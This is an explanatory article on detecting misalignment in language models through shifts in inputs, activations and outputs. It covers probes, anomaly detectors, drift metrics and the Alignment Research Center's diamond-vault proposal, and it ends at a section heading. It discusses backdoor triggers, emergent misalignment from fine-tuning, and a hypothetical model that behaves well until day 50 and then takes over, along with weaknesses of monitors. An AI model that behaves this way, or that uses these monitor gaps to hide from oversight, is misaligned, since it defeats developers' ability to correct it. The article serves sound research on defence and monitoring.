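# Input shift and activation shift as warning signs of misalignment

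## What are input shift, activation shift and misalignment?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text, one small piece at a time. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. People can monitor a model for problems by checking its input text, its activations or its output text. An input shift is a difference between the current input and the text that developers used to fit the model or its monitor. An activation shift is a change in the usual pattern of the activations. Safety researchers want to know whether activation shifts are a sign of misalignment, which is roughly behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. Such a sign would be valuable if it appeared earlier than any sign in the text, or if it covered cases where the text looks normal.

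### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model processes such a question. The software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block transforms the list at each position separately. Both blocks add their results to the list instead of overwriting it, so each token position carries a running total from layer to layer, called the residual stream.

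After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then turns those scores into probabilities. The software samples a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. A 300-word answer takes several hundred runs.

The quantities involved are large. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position, so a question of 100 tokens produces about 13 million numbers in the residual stream alone. Monitors keep a small part of this. Many read one layer at the last position, because attention only looks backwards and the last position is the only one with access to the whole text. According to *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on running such monitors in live services,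 the residual stream has become the standard place to attach them. (Some papers reserve "activations" for values inside the feed-forward blocks. The broader sense, which includes the residual stream, is the one that matters for monitoring.)

Input measurements come from the text before it enters the first layer, and activation measurements come from inside the model's layers. Output measurements come from the next-token probabilities, the sampled text or, if the model uses software tools, its actions. The line between input and output is a little blurred because the model processes each sampled token on its next pass. A sensible convention is to count what users, documents and tools supply as input and everything the model generates as output.

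### Two causes of activation shift

A model's activations depend on its input tokens and its weights, the numbers set during training. An activation shift must therefore come from a change in the tokens or the weights, apart from rounding differences between computers.

A model's activations can shift because its inputs change, even when its weights stay the same. For example, a shop's chatbot might answer questions in English about late parcels for a year, then start receiving questions in Portuguese when the shop opens a branch in Portugal. Its activations would then look quite unlike the previous year's. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) studies shifts of this sort. It fits detectors to the activations that a model produces on easy, trusted questions, then gives the same model much harder questions and scores how unusual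 the new activations are. A long conversation also gives fixed weights new inputs, since each turn adds to the text that the model processes.

Now suppose the shop wants a friendlier chatbot and fine-tunes the model on old transcripts. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. The shop then reruns the same hundred test questions. Because the questions haven't changed, any change in the activations comes from the new weights. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* to study emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Every ten training steps, they ran the same 115 neutral prompts through the current state of the model, known as a checkpoint, and recorded how far the average activations had moved from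 their starting point.

In a real service, the model's weights and inputs often change together, for instance when a company updates its model in the same week that a new group of customers arrives. Engineers cannot separate the two effects using logs of live activations. They can isolate the effect of the new weights by running the same prompts through the old and new versions, and the effect of the new inputs by running old and new prompts through a single version.

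Neither cause implies that anything is wrong. Portuguese input can shift activations without any misbehaviour, and so can harmless training. Nghiem and colleagues found that in two of their four models, fine-tuning on ordinary mathematics problems pushed the activations in the same direction as fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, but less far. Researchers can easily detect a shift with a distance formula or a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as a few active features), but with either method it is difficult to tell whether the shift is dangerous.

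### Misalignment, error and misuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's tendency to act, with whatever abilities it has, against what people intend or value or against their norms. For monitoring, it is more convenient to define misalignment more narrowly, as behaviour or goals that the model's developers did not intend, excluding plain errors and harmful use by users.

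*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives examples that distinguish misalignment from mistakes and misuse. If a system running a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance, that is a mistake. If a hacker directs a model to help attack infrastructure, that is misuse. If a model gives confident answers that survive human checking although, in the paper's terms, it knows they are wrong, that is misalignment. The paper uses "know" very loosely, to include a learned bias that works like an instinct and cases where training has left the model treating a harmful action as good.

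*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide by Carter Musheno published by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a broader definition of misalignment that covers any divergence from what developers or users intended. Even a chatbot that advises someone to walk to a car wash counts. This definition is so broad that it groups together faults that should look different inside the model. A model that computes the correct answer but outputs another may well have the correct answer in its activations for a monitor to find, whereas a model that lacks the relevant fact does not.

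*Alignment Risk Update* (2026), from the company Anthropic, also leaves honest mistakes and intentional misuse out of its threat model. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the company's later definition, from August 2026, which makes misalignment a property of a particular computation. A computation counts as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it clearly objectionable and if it could plausibly influence the output, even if nobody can observe it. Mowshowitz likes the definition but objects that breaking a rule can be justified in context. He also passes on a point from the researcher Nate Soares, that a merely careless system can do damage and bring about misaligned systems without meeting the definition itself.

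If Anthropic's definition is right, a harmless-looking answer can never show whether a model is misaligned, which is a strong reason to look at activations. The definition also makes monitors hard to test, because experimenters need to know which cases are bad before they can say whether a monitor caught them. In practice, they either judge cases by the model's behaviour or deliberately introduce the fault themselves.

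### Model organisms, backdoors and probes

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known fault, by analogy with the fruit flies used in genetics. A common planted fault is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code unless the prompt contains a certain phrase. Attackers can also create backdoors by secretly adding poisoned examples to training data.

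Model organisms are misaligned by design, so experimenters know reliably what is wrong with them, though they are somewhat less realistic as a result. Anthropic has trained misaligned models on purpose, but found that small changes to its normal training process did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. Deliberately trained misalignment may therefore be easier or harder to detect than misalignment that arises by accident.

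The most common tool for reading activations is the probe, a small classifier. To build one, a researcher collects prompts labeled, for example, "safe" or "unsafe", records each prompt's activations at a chosen layer, and fits a formula that separates the two groups. The formula is usually logistic regression, score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))), where h is the list of activations, w contains one weight per activation, and b is a single offset. For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 adjustable values, compared with billions in the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) averages activations from one layer over the last eight tokens of the prompt, and applies a probe fitted on one model to that model's successor without changing the probe.

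Probes began as a tool of language research. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace their spread to studies in the 2010s, which found that probes could often recover facts such as sentence length or grammatical category from a layer's activations. But a model doesn't necessarily use all the information in its activations, and a flexible enough probe may learn to work out the answer for itself. When researchers have no labelled examples of the fault, they turn to anomaly detection, which flags cases that differ from a trusted set.

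A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It is generated text and so counts as an output, though it can be mistaken for a view of the model's internals. A text monitor, meaning a person, classifier or language model that judges only from text or actions, can read it. A probe uses the activations from which the model generated it.

### What "earlier" and "different" mean

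Claims that activations give earlier warning use the word in three senses.

"Earlier in training" means that the activations shift at a checkpoint before the one where behaviour turns bad. The lead time is measured in training steps. Nghiem and colleagues report that their monitor raised an alarm at or before the behavioural change in 20 of 24 dangerous training runs. That count may include alarms at the same checkpoint as the change, which have no lead time.

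Within a response, "earlier" means that a monitor raises an alarm before the bad text appears, and the lead is measured in tokens. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), probes given only part of a model's chain of thought could predict whether its final response would be aligned, though how well depended on how much of the reasoning they had and how far ahead they had to predict. The comparison here is with monitoring the output text. A monitor on the input can always act even sooner, because the whole question is available before the model computes anything.

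A warning sign can also be called earlier if it appears with a smaller share of harmful training data. Suppose five copies of a model are fine-tuned on data of which 0, 5, 10, 25 and 50 per cent is harmful. If the 5 per cent copy's activations already differ from the clean copy's in a way that points to misalignment, but answers get worse only once the share reaches 25 per cent, the activation measurement is more sensitive. The activation shift need not come before the worse answers in time, however, because each copy has finished training and the 5 per cent copy may never misbehave.

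A measurement gives a different warning, as opposed to an early one, when it catches cases that the other measurements miss. Suppose a probe and a text monitor each catch six of ten bad responses. If they catch the same six, the probe only confirms what the monitor caught. If only three are common to both, together they catch nine, so the probe is useful even if it never catches a response first.

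### Scoring a monitor

How early a monitor gives warning means little without its error rates, because a monitor that flags every response always warns early. The table shows ten invented responses, four of them bad, and a monitor's score for each. The monitor flags any response that scores above 0.5.

| Response | Score | Truth | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | bad | yes |
| B | 0.90 | bad | yes |
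| C | 0.80 | good | yes |
| D | 0.70 | bad | yes |
| E | 0.55 | good | yes |
| F | 0.40 | good | no |
| G | 0.35 | bad | no |
| H | 0.30 | good | no |
| I | 0.20 | good | no |
| J | 0.10 | good | no |

Recall is the share of bad cases the monitor catches, here three of four, or 75 per cent. (Some papers instead give the false negative rate, the share missed, which is 25 per cent.) The false positive rate is the share of good cases it wrongly flags, here two of six, or 33 per cent. Accuracy is 70 per cent, but a monitor that never flagged anything would score 60 per cent on the same list because most of the responses are good. Balanced accuracy averages the share of bad cases caught and the share of good cases not flagged, which removes that advantage. The monitor in the table gets (75 + 67) / 2, or 71 per cent, and the monitor that never flags gets 50 per cent.

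All these figures change with the threshold. At 0.85, the monitor would catch two of the four bad responses and flag no good ones. At 0.33, it would catch all four but also flag three good ones. AUROC measures performance without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad response scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a bad and a good response. The bad one scores higher in 20 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

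A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be unusable when bad cases are rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor has 75 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 2 per cent. Out of a million responses, it catches 75 of the 100 bad ones and flags about 20,000 good ones, so roughly one alarm in 270 is genuine. Bad cases are seldom this rare in test sets. For example, 217 of the 468 checkpoints on which Nghiem and colleagues tested their monitors were dangerous.

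## Why can activations shift when inputs barely change?

While a model's weights stay fixed, its activations depend only on the text it processes, which limits what anyone can learn from them. A divergence is a number that measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, applying the same calculation to two distributions never increases the divergence between them. Two batches of prompts therefore cannot differ more in their activations than they do as text.

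Activations can still shift a lot when the input seems to have barely changed. Monitors use a simple measure of change, such as distance from the average, because the full divergence between two batches of prompts is too complicated to measure for real text. A change that is tiny on the simple measure in the input may be large on the same measure inside the model.

### The limit

The theorem is easy to prove for total variation, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Suppose the total variation between last week's prompts and this week's is 0.02, and an engineer sets an alarm for whenever one activation exceeds 3. Each prompt either pushes that activation above 3 or doesn't, so the alarm picks out a particular set of prompts. The alarm rate is the probability of that set, which differs by at most 0.02 between the two weeks. The same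 limit applies to any other alarm the engineer could build from the activations.

Next-token probabilities likewise cannot differ more than the activations at any given layer do, because the model computes them from those activations. This holds only when all of the layer's activations are included. A monitor that reads only the last position may miss information that attention brings in from earlier positions at a later layer.

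The theorem leaves open whether the model loses information about its input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that it almost never does. If developers start from random weights and train in the standard way, any two different prompts produce different activations at the last token with probability one. The proof assumes smooth components, and rounding could in principle break the guarantee. The team also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same activations. They recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without error, from the activations at one layer of GPT-2 Small, an older model. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes recovery as a problem with only one correct answer, which is difficult to compute efficiently.

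Activations contain the same information as the prompt, but they change which differences are large. Nikolaou and colleagues measured the smallest distance between the activations of any two of 100,000 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. It was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. Activations tend to get bigger with depth, so part of this increase is probably just a change of scale.

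### A trigger in one coordinate out of a hundred

Suppose each input is a list of 100 independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A trigger adds 3 to one of them. A simple input monitor adds up the squares of all 100 numbers, which gives the squared distance from the average input. For ordinary inputs, this total averages 100, with a standard deviation of √200, or 14.1. The trigger raises the average by 3² = 9, which is only 0.64 standard deviations, and ordinary variation in the other 99 numbers mostly hides it.

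Now suppose the model contains a unit that copies only the triggered coordinate. The square of its value averages 1 for ordinary inputs, with a standard deviation of √2 (about 1.41). With the trigger, it averages 10, a rise of 6.4 standard deviations. If an engineer sets each monitor to flag 1 per cent of ordinary inputs, the input monitor flags about 5 per cent of triggered inputs and the activation monitor flags about 66 per cent.

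The unit has no information that the input lacks. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the theorem covers, is 3²/2 = 4.5 both between triggered and ordinary inputs and between the unit's values on them. An input monitor that checked only the right coordinate would do just as well, but its designer would have to know which coordinate that was.

If the model ignored the coordinate, its activations would stay the same however much the coordinate changed. That is often an advantage, because a change that the model ignores cannot affect its behaviour. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that every token given to a real language model has some effect on its activations, but the effect may be too small to notice.

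The example favors activation monitors because it assumes that the engineer has found the right unit. A monitor that sums the squares of all 4,096 numbers in a residual stream has the same problem as the input monitor. If those numbers were independent and standard normal, the sum would have a standard deviation of 90.5, and a shift of 3 in one of them would raise it by only 0.1 standard deviations. To raise the sum by 6.4 standard deviations, the trigger would have to shift that number by 24 or change many numbers at once.

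### Information that a simple monitor can use

The theorem does not account for limits on a monitor's computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. With unlimited computing power, anyone could decrypt them and learn the opponent's plans, so the messages already contain that information in the usual mathematical sense. In practice, they are useless until someone decrypts them. The paper defines usable information as how much seeing the data improves an observer's best prediction using only a limited family of prediction rules. Processing the data can increase usable information, although it can never increase information in the usual sense.

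Probes are a limited family of predictors. Suppose a model misbehaves when exactly one of two phrases appears in the prompt, and each phrase appears independently half the time. A logistic regression with one input for each phrase does best by predicting a 50% chance of misbehavior every time. But if the model contains a unit that equals 1 when exactly one phrase is present and 0 otherwise, a logistic regression on that unit is always right. The unit raises the usable information from 0 bits to 1. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about data in general, which may look random to one observer and structured to another with more computing power.

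Processing can make information harder to read, as encryption does. A model could turn an obvious warning in the prompt into a form that no simple probe can read.

### Where the limit does not apply

The inequality requires both sets of inputs to go through the same calculation, so it no longer applies once fine-tuning changes the weights. Suppose a unit equals x in the old model and x + 3 in the new one, where x is again standard normal. On the same prompts, the divergence between the two models' activations is 4.5, although the divergence between the inputs is zero. This is why Nghiem and colleagues could track activation drift with a fixed set of prompts. Fine-tuning can also shift outputs more than activations. If developers fine-tune only the last layer, the answers may change while the activations in earlier layers stay exactly the same.

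The limit also matters little for a text monitor that does not know the weights, because without them it cannot run the model on the prompt to obtain the activations. Whether the prompt is dangerous may depend on the weights. For instance, a backdoor's trigger can be a phrase that looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't know about the backdoor. Outputs are ambiguous in the same way, since an identically worded denial can be a lie from one model and true from another.

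### The diamond in the vault

The hardest cases for a text monitor are those where the input and output both look normal. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes catching them by flagging outputs that a model produces for an unusual reason. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it has worked out internally.) In its main example, a model predicts what the cameras in a diamond vault will show over the next hour. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there or because a thief will tamper with the cameras, and the owner wants to know which.

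The proposed test goes as follows:

1. Collect trusted cases in which the diamond appears to be safe and really is.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and the range of inputs, for why the model predicts the diamond in these cases.
3. In a new case, check whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction.

The prediction is so specific that there ought to be an explanation for it. Millions of pixels have to form a diamond, the views from different cameras have to agree, and the diamond has to look the same from one moment to the next. If the model simulates physics, the explanation might be that light bounces off a stable arrangement of atoms and into the cameras. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the picture doesn't change, but the explanation fails because the atoms did not stay in place. It also fails if the thief shows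 the cameras a recording.

A model can process a strange input in the usual way or an ordinary input in a strange way, so looking for unusual inputs is different from looking for unusual processing. The blogger awestover gives the example of a model that behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Testers could not produce the trigger, so they would have no examples of the bad behaviour to train a probe on. A mechanistic anomaly detector, which looks for unusual processing, would need only examples of normal behaviour. The Alignment Research Center hopes that such a detector would also catch a model that gives honest answers in training only because it is waiting for a chance to deceive. Such detectors have worked on some language models and tasks and failed on others.

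### Harmless new behaviour

A detector that flags every new mechanism will flag a lot of good behaviour. Suppose the trusted cases include no attempted thefts, and the AI then finds a clever way to stop a thief. The Alignment Research Center concedes that its method might flag this defence just as it would flag tampering. Daniel Filan, who interviewed the Center's Mark Xu on the podcast AXRP, imagined the devil challenging the AI to chess for the diamond. The AI's reasoning would be new because it had never thought about chess before, but the owner would certainly want it to play.

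When circumstances change slowly, people could investigate each alarm and add harmless mechanisms to the trusted set. Xu told Filan that with a million trusted cases, and new cases from the same distribution, the false alarm rate should be around one in a million. This is too optimistic if there are many rare mechanisms. If 10,000 of the million trusted cases each involve a mechanism found in no other case, then about 1 per cent of new cases will involve a mechanism absent from the trusted set. There may also be no time to investigate, and awestover points out that switching off an AI could itself be catastrophic if people were relying on it for something important.

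The Center's more ambitious answer lets the diamond be safe for any reason but requires it to *appear* safe for the normal reason. This takes at least two sensors, such as a camera and a scale under the diamond. In the example Xu gave Filan, the diamond is present in half of the trusted cases, so each sensor reports it half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would report it in a quarter of cases, but both report it in half because a real diamond sets off both. A good explanation of the trusted cases must include this common cause. It can leave out the possibility that both sensors go wrong at once, which might happen in one case in a million.

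In a new case, the detector looks for an explanation that covers 99.9 per cent of the trusted behaviour and accounts for each sensor's reading separately but not for both together. If it finds one, it raises the alarm. Such an explanation exists if the AI has tampered with each sensor. None exists if the AI has built a wall to keep the thief out, because the wall keeps the diamond in place and the diamond sets off both sensors. Filan objected that a single fact, the AI's wish to make the diamond appear safe, could explain both readings. Xu replied that the explanation would have to include how the AI altered each sensor, but admitted that this part was confusing. The Alignment Research Center had mostly set the idea aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

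### What counts as the same reason

Nobody has a satisfactory definition of when two outputs have the same reason. Filan described an AI that plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Each day it checks the date and follows the plan, so in a broad sense it does the same thing on day 50 as on day 3. Xu answered that any explanation of its good behaviour in training would have to include that the date check always gives the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation fails. But a harmless model whose training data ended in 2023 could set off the same kind of alarm when the date changes to 2024.

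The Center hopes to define explanations using heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by treating its parts as independent unless there is a known reason not to. It also mentions causal scrubbing, a Redwood Research method that tests an explanation by swapping in inputs that are equivalent according to the explanation, then checking whether the model performs as before. awestover points out that a swap can make the model perform better than it does without the swap, so a false explanation may score well.

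In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik recommends working without a definition for now and building harder and harder test cases, such as backdoors. Erik also warns that these may be poor stand-ins for scheming, because a scheming model would misbehave for the first time without being trained to.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, define a shared mechanism in a way that a computer can test. They make many small random changes to a model's weights and record the effect on its loss, which measures how badly the altered model predicts a given answer. If two answers rely on the same mechanism, a change that damages it should raise both losses. The method flags a new case if its loss does not rise and fall with the losses on trusted cases. It detected planted backdoors well without using activations,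 which an attacker can disguise. However, losses that move together are only evidence of a shared mechanism, because two different mechanisms that use some of the same weights could produce the same pattern.

Xu was not confident about the Center's own approach, and told Filan that the most likely outcome was that none of it would work.

### Bad mechanisms in the trusted data

The detector learns what is normal from the trusted cases, so it may learn to accept a bad mechanism already at work in them. The Alignment Research Center proposes assuming that bad mechanisms are rare and being pessimistic about which ones they are. Suppose the diamond appears safe in 10,000 trusted cases. In 9,000 of them nobody tried to steal it, in 995 the lock held, and in 5 a thief looped the camera footage. The owner does not know which mechanisms are bad, but believes the bad ones account for at most 0.1 per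 cent of cases. The detector checks every set of mechanisms that explains at least 99.9 per cent of the trusted cases, and raises the alarm if any of these sets fails to explain the new case. All of these sets include the first two mechanisms, but some leave out the looped footage. The detector therefore raises the alarm if a thief loops the footage again, but not if the lock holds again.

The method fails if the owner's limit is too low. At 0.01 per cent, every set would have to include the looped footage, and the detector would miss the next loop. If the limit is too high, or harmless mechanisms are rare, the detector will raise false alarms. In the Center's extreme example, a billion equally common harmless mechanisms keep the diamond in view and the owner sets the limit at one in a billion, so the detector cannot distinguish any of them from tampering.

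Filan and Xu also discussed how anyone would know that the trusted cases were clean. Xu did not have a full answer, but suggested starting with an untrained model, whose random actions could not hack every sensor, and checking whether the diamond appears for the same reason under the trained model.

A limit on rare bad cases does not help against a bad motive present in every case. The AI waiting for day 50 has the same plan on every trusted day. Under Anthropic's definition, it could count as misaligned from day 1, because the plan is objectionable and could influence its output. Even if Xu's reply is right, the detector would have nothing to flag until the date check changed on day 50, the day the AI acts.

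## How is a shift measured in inputs, activations and outputs?

Every measure of shift compares new data with a reference, such as a set of trusted prompts, an earlier version of the model, or labelled examples of a fault. The choice of reference largely determines what the measure can detect.

### Inputs

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)),

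where p is the probability that the model gave each token before seeing it. If a two-token text has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, its perplexity is 10, as if the model had been choosing between ten equally likely tokens each time. An engineer can fine-tune a small language model on trusted prompts and flag any new prompt with a high perplexity.

Perplexity works on single prompts and needs no examples of bad ones, but it misses strange requests in ordinary words, including some backdoor triggers. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) reports that it also fails on repetitive text, because repeating a phrase makes a text much more probable. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared real chatbot prompts from different periods. An embedding-based score called MAUVE, which is near 1 when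 two sets of texts are alike, averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and 0.96 between random samples. Perplexity stayed closer to its random baseline. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models had seen so much text in pretraining that they could predict the later prompts fairly well too.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two batches of embeddings using a kernel, which is a formula for similarity. A common kernel is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²). It equals 1 when x and y are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. Then

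MMD² = (average k within the old batch) + (average k within the new batch) − 2 × (average k between batches).

The average similarity within a batch leaves out each item's similarity to itself. Suppose the embeddings are single numbers, σ is 1, the old batch is {0, 1} and the new batch is {3, 4}. The similarity within each batch is 0.61 and the average similarity between them is 0.04, so MMD² is about 1.13. For two large batches from the same distribution, MMD² would be close to 0.

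*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) used MMD to detect people copying a model by sending it thousands of questions that each look innocent. The test compared windows of 1,500 queries with past traffic. It flagged 0.3 per cent of ordinary windows and every window made up entirely of attack queries. It caught 93.7 per cent of windows in which a tenth of the queries were attacks, but only 59 per cent when a twentieth were. MMD does not identify which queries were responsible, and it misses any difference that the embedding does not capture.

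Another method is to train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, then test it on prompts it has not seen. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) helped to popularise this approach. If the two sets are equal in size and come from the same distribution, accuracy should be about 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of √(1/4n) for n test prompts. With 1,000 test prompts that is 1.6 percentage points, so 55 per cent accuracy would be strong evidence of a shift. As *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out, the method works poorly on small data sets, because some of the data must be used for training. Small shifts also take a lot of data to detect. If the total variation distance between two weeks' prompts is 0.02, even the best possible classifier is right only 51 per cent of the time, and it takes 10,000 test prompts to put that two standard deviations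 above chance. A large shift may be trivial, such as a new date in the prompt template.

### Outputs

The simplest output measures use the next-token probabilities p(v) from a single model. Confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Entropy, H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), measures how spread out they are. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, confidence is 0.7 and entropy is 0.80, compared with 1.10 if all three were equally likely. (These figures use natural logarithms.)

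Neither measure requires a second model, but low confidence often has a harmless cause, such as a story that could begin in many ways. High confidence doesn't rule out a shift either. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that being unsure of a label is different from receiving an unfamiliar kind of input. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat. A language model trained to give bad medical advice may be just as confident in that advice.

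To compare two models, an engineer can run both on the same text and calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their next-token probabilities p and q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) [log p(v) − log q(v)].

Suppose the old model gives "no" a probability of 0.9 and "yes" 0.1, and the new model gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.37 from old to new and 0.51 from new to old. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses both directions, always weighting by the probabilities of whichever model wrote the text. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the choice by comparing each model with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

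JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

Here it is 0.10. It can never exceed log 2, or 0.69, so a few extreme tokens cannot dominate an average.

A large shift at a few token positions can be hard to see in an average. If 2 positions in 100 have a divergence of 0.5 and the rest have none, the average is 0.01. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The divergence between the two versions was close to zero at more than 83 per cent of token positions for one model and more than 98 per cent for another. Yet replacing a small fraction of the trained model's tokens with the original model's choices undid the gains from training.

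One problem with looking at the largest divergences is that they may reflect style. Those examined in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) included one model writing formulas between double dollar signs and the other between single ones. *Diff Mining* (2026) instead looks for patterns across many texts, ranking tokens by how often their scores are among those that changed most.

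Outsiders can run similar tests on a commercial service if it reveals some of its log probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities for the first token of the reply. They averaged each token's log probability at two times, then took the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. To judge whether the difference was larger than chance would produce, they shuffled the recordings between the two times and recalculated the difference. The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but not what that step had taught the model.

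When a service returns only text, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the answers, using about ten per prompt. It found that 11 of 31 commercial services differed from the model released by the developer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that running the same model with different software can also cause this test to detect a difference.

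These measures can show that outputs have changed without showing that they have got worse. To test for that, researchers usually calculate a rate of judged misbehaviour, the share of scored answers judged misaligned. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) samples 100 answers to each of eight questions, has a model grade their alignment from 0 to 100, and counts scores below 50 as misaligned. Nghiem and colleagues count only scores below 30, so the same answers could produce a lower rate.

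Judges also make mistakes. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), the judge flagged 85.1 per cent of the answers that people considered misaligned and correctly passed 98.9 per cent of the others. If 1 per cent of a model's answers are misaligned, a judge with those error rates will flag about 1.9 per cent of all answers, and more than half of those it flags will not be misaligned.

Small samples can also make claims of early warning unreliable. If one answer in 1,000 is bad, a test of 800 answers has a 45 per cent chance of containing no bad answers. An activation monitor may then seem to give early warning only because the researchers sampled too few answers to detect that behaviour had already changed.

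### Distance from trusted activations

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation vector h is from the average of a trusted set, allowing for how the activations normally vary together. If the trusted set has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records every variance and every pairwise covariance, the squared distance is

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Take two activations, x and y, with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, so that they usually rise and fall together. The formula becomes

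D² = (x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19.

The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at an ordinary distance of √8 from the origin, but D² is 0.8/0.19 = 4.2 for (2, 2) and 15.2/0.19 = 80 for (2, −2). They differ because trusted cases have a variance of 1.9 along the diagonal where x and y are equal, and only 0.1 along the diagonal where they are opposite. If the activations are normally distributed, about 12 per cent of trusted cases are more unusual than (2, 2), and practically none are as unusual as (2, −2). A monitor that checked each activation separately would miss this difference, because every value in both points is either 2 or −2.

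The method needs many trusted examples but no bad ones. A residual stream of 4,096 numbers has a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the matrix can't be inverted with fewer than 4,096 trusted examples. Engineers often keep only the directions in which the trusted examples vary most, but this may discard the direction that matters. Li and colleagues tested the distance on image classifiers and found that using only the most relevant directions raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for one kind of image worked poorly for others.

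Mahalanobis distance also assumes that trusted cases form a single cloud. If they form two, for example one for code and one for conversation, the average may lie in the empty space between them, and a strange case there will look perfectly normal. One remedy is to measure the distance to the nearest of several clouds. Another is the local outlier factor, which compares a case only with its neighbours:

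LOF(h) = (average density around h's k nearest trusted cases) / (density around h).

Density here is one divided by the average distance to the k nearest trusted cases, though the full definition limits the effect of very small distances. If a new case is 3 units from its neighbours, and they are 1 unit from theirs, its score is 3. If the neighbours are also 3 units from theirs, its score is 1, which is normal. The monitor must store the whole trusted set, and a small cluster of bad cases in that set will make similar cases look normal. The two methods often give similar results. Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between their AUROCs across data sets and layers.

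When the weights have changed, the simplest measure is the size of the mean difference between the two checkpoints' activations on the same prompts, ‖h̄_new − h̄_old‖. This requires access to both checkpoints but no labels. It does not show what changed, and opposite changes cancel out. If an activation rises by 3 on half the prompts and falls by 3 on the other half, its mean difference is zero.

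The mean difference itself, as opposed to its size, can reveal what a model was fine-tuned on. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages the difference over 10,000 unrelated texts, at the middle layer and the first five tokens. The team could often identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as cake baking, by translating the result into tokens and by adding it to a model's activations as the model wrote. They warn that such clear traces may come from training on one narrow subject. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed them, so model organisms may make activation shifts look easier to detect than they usually are.

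### Filtering a difference with a sparse autoencoder

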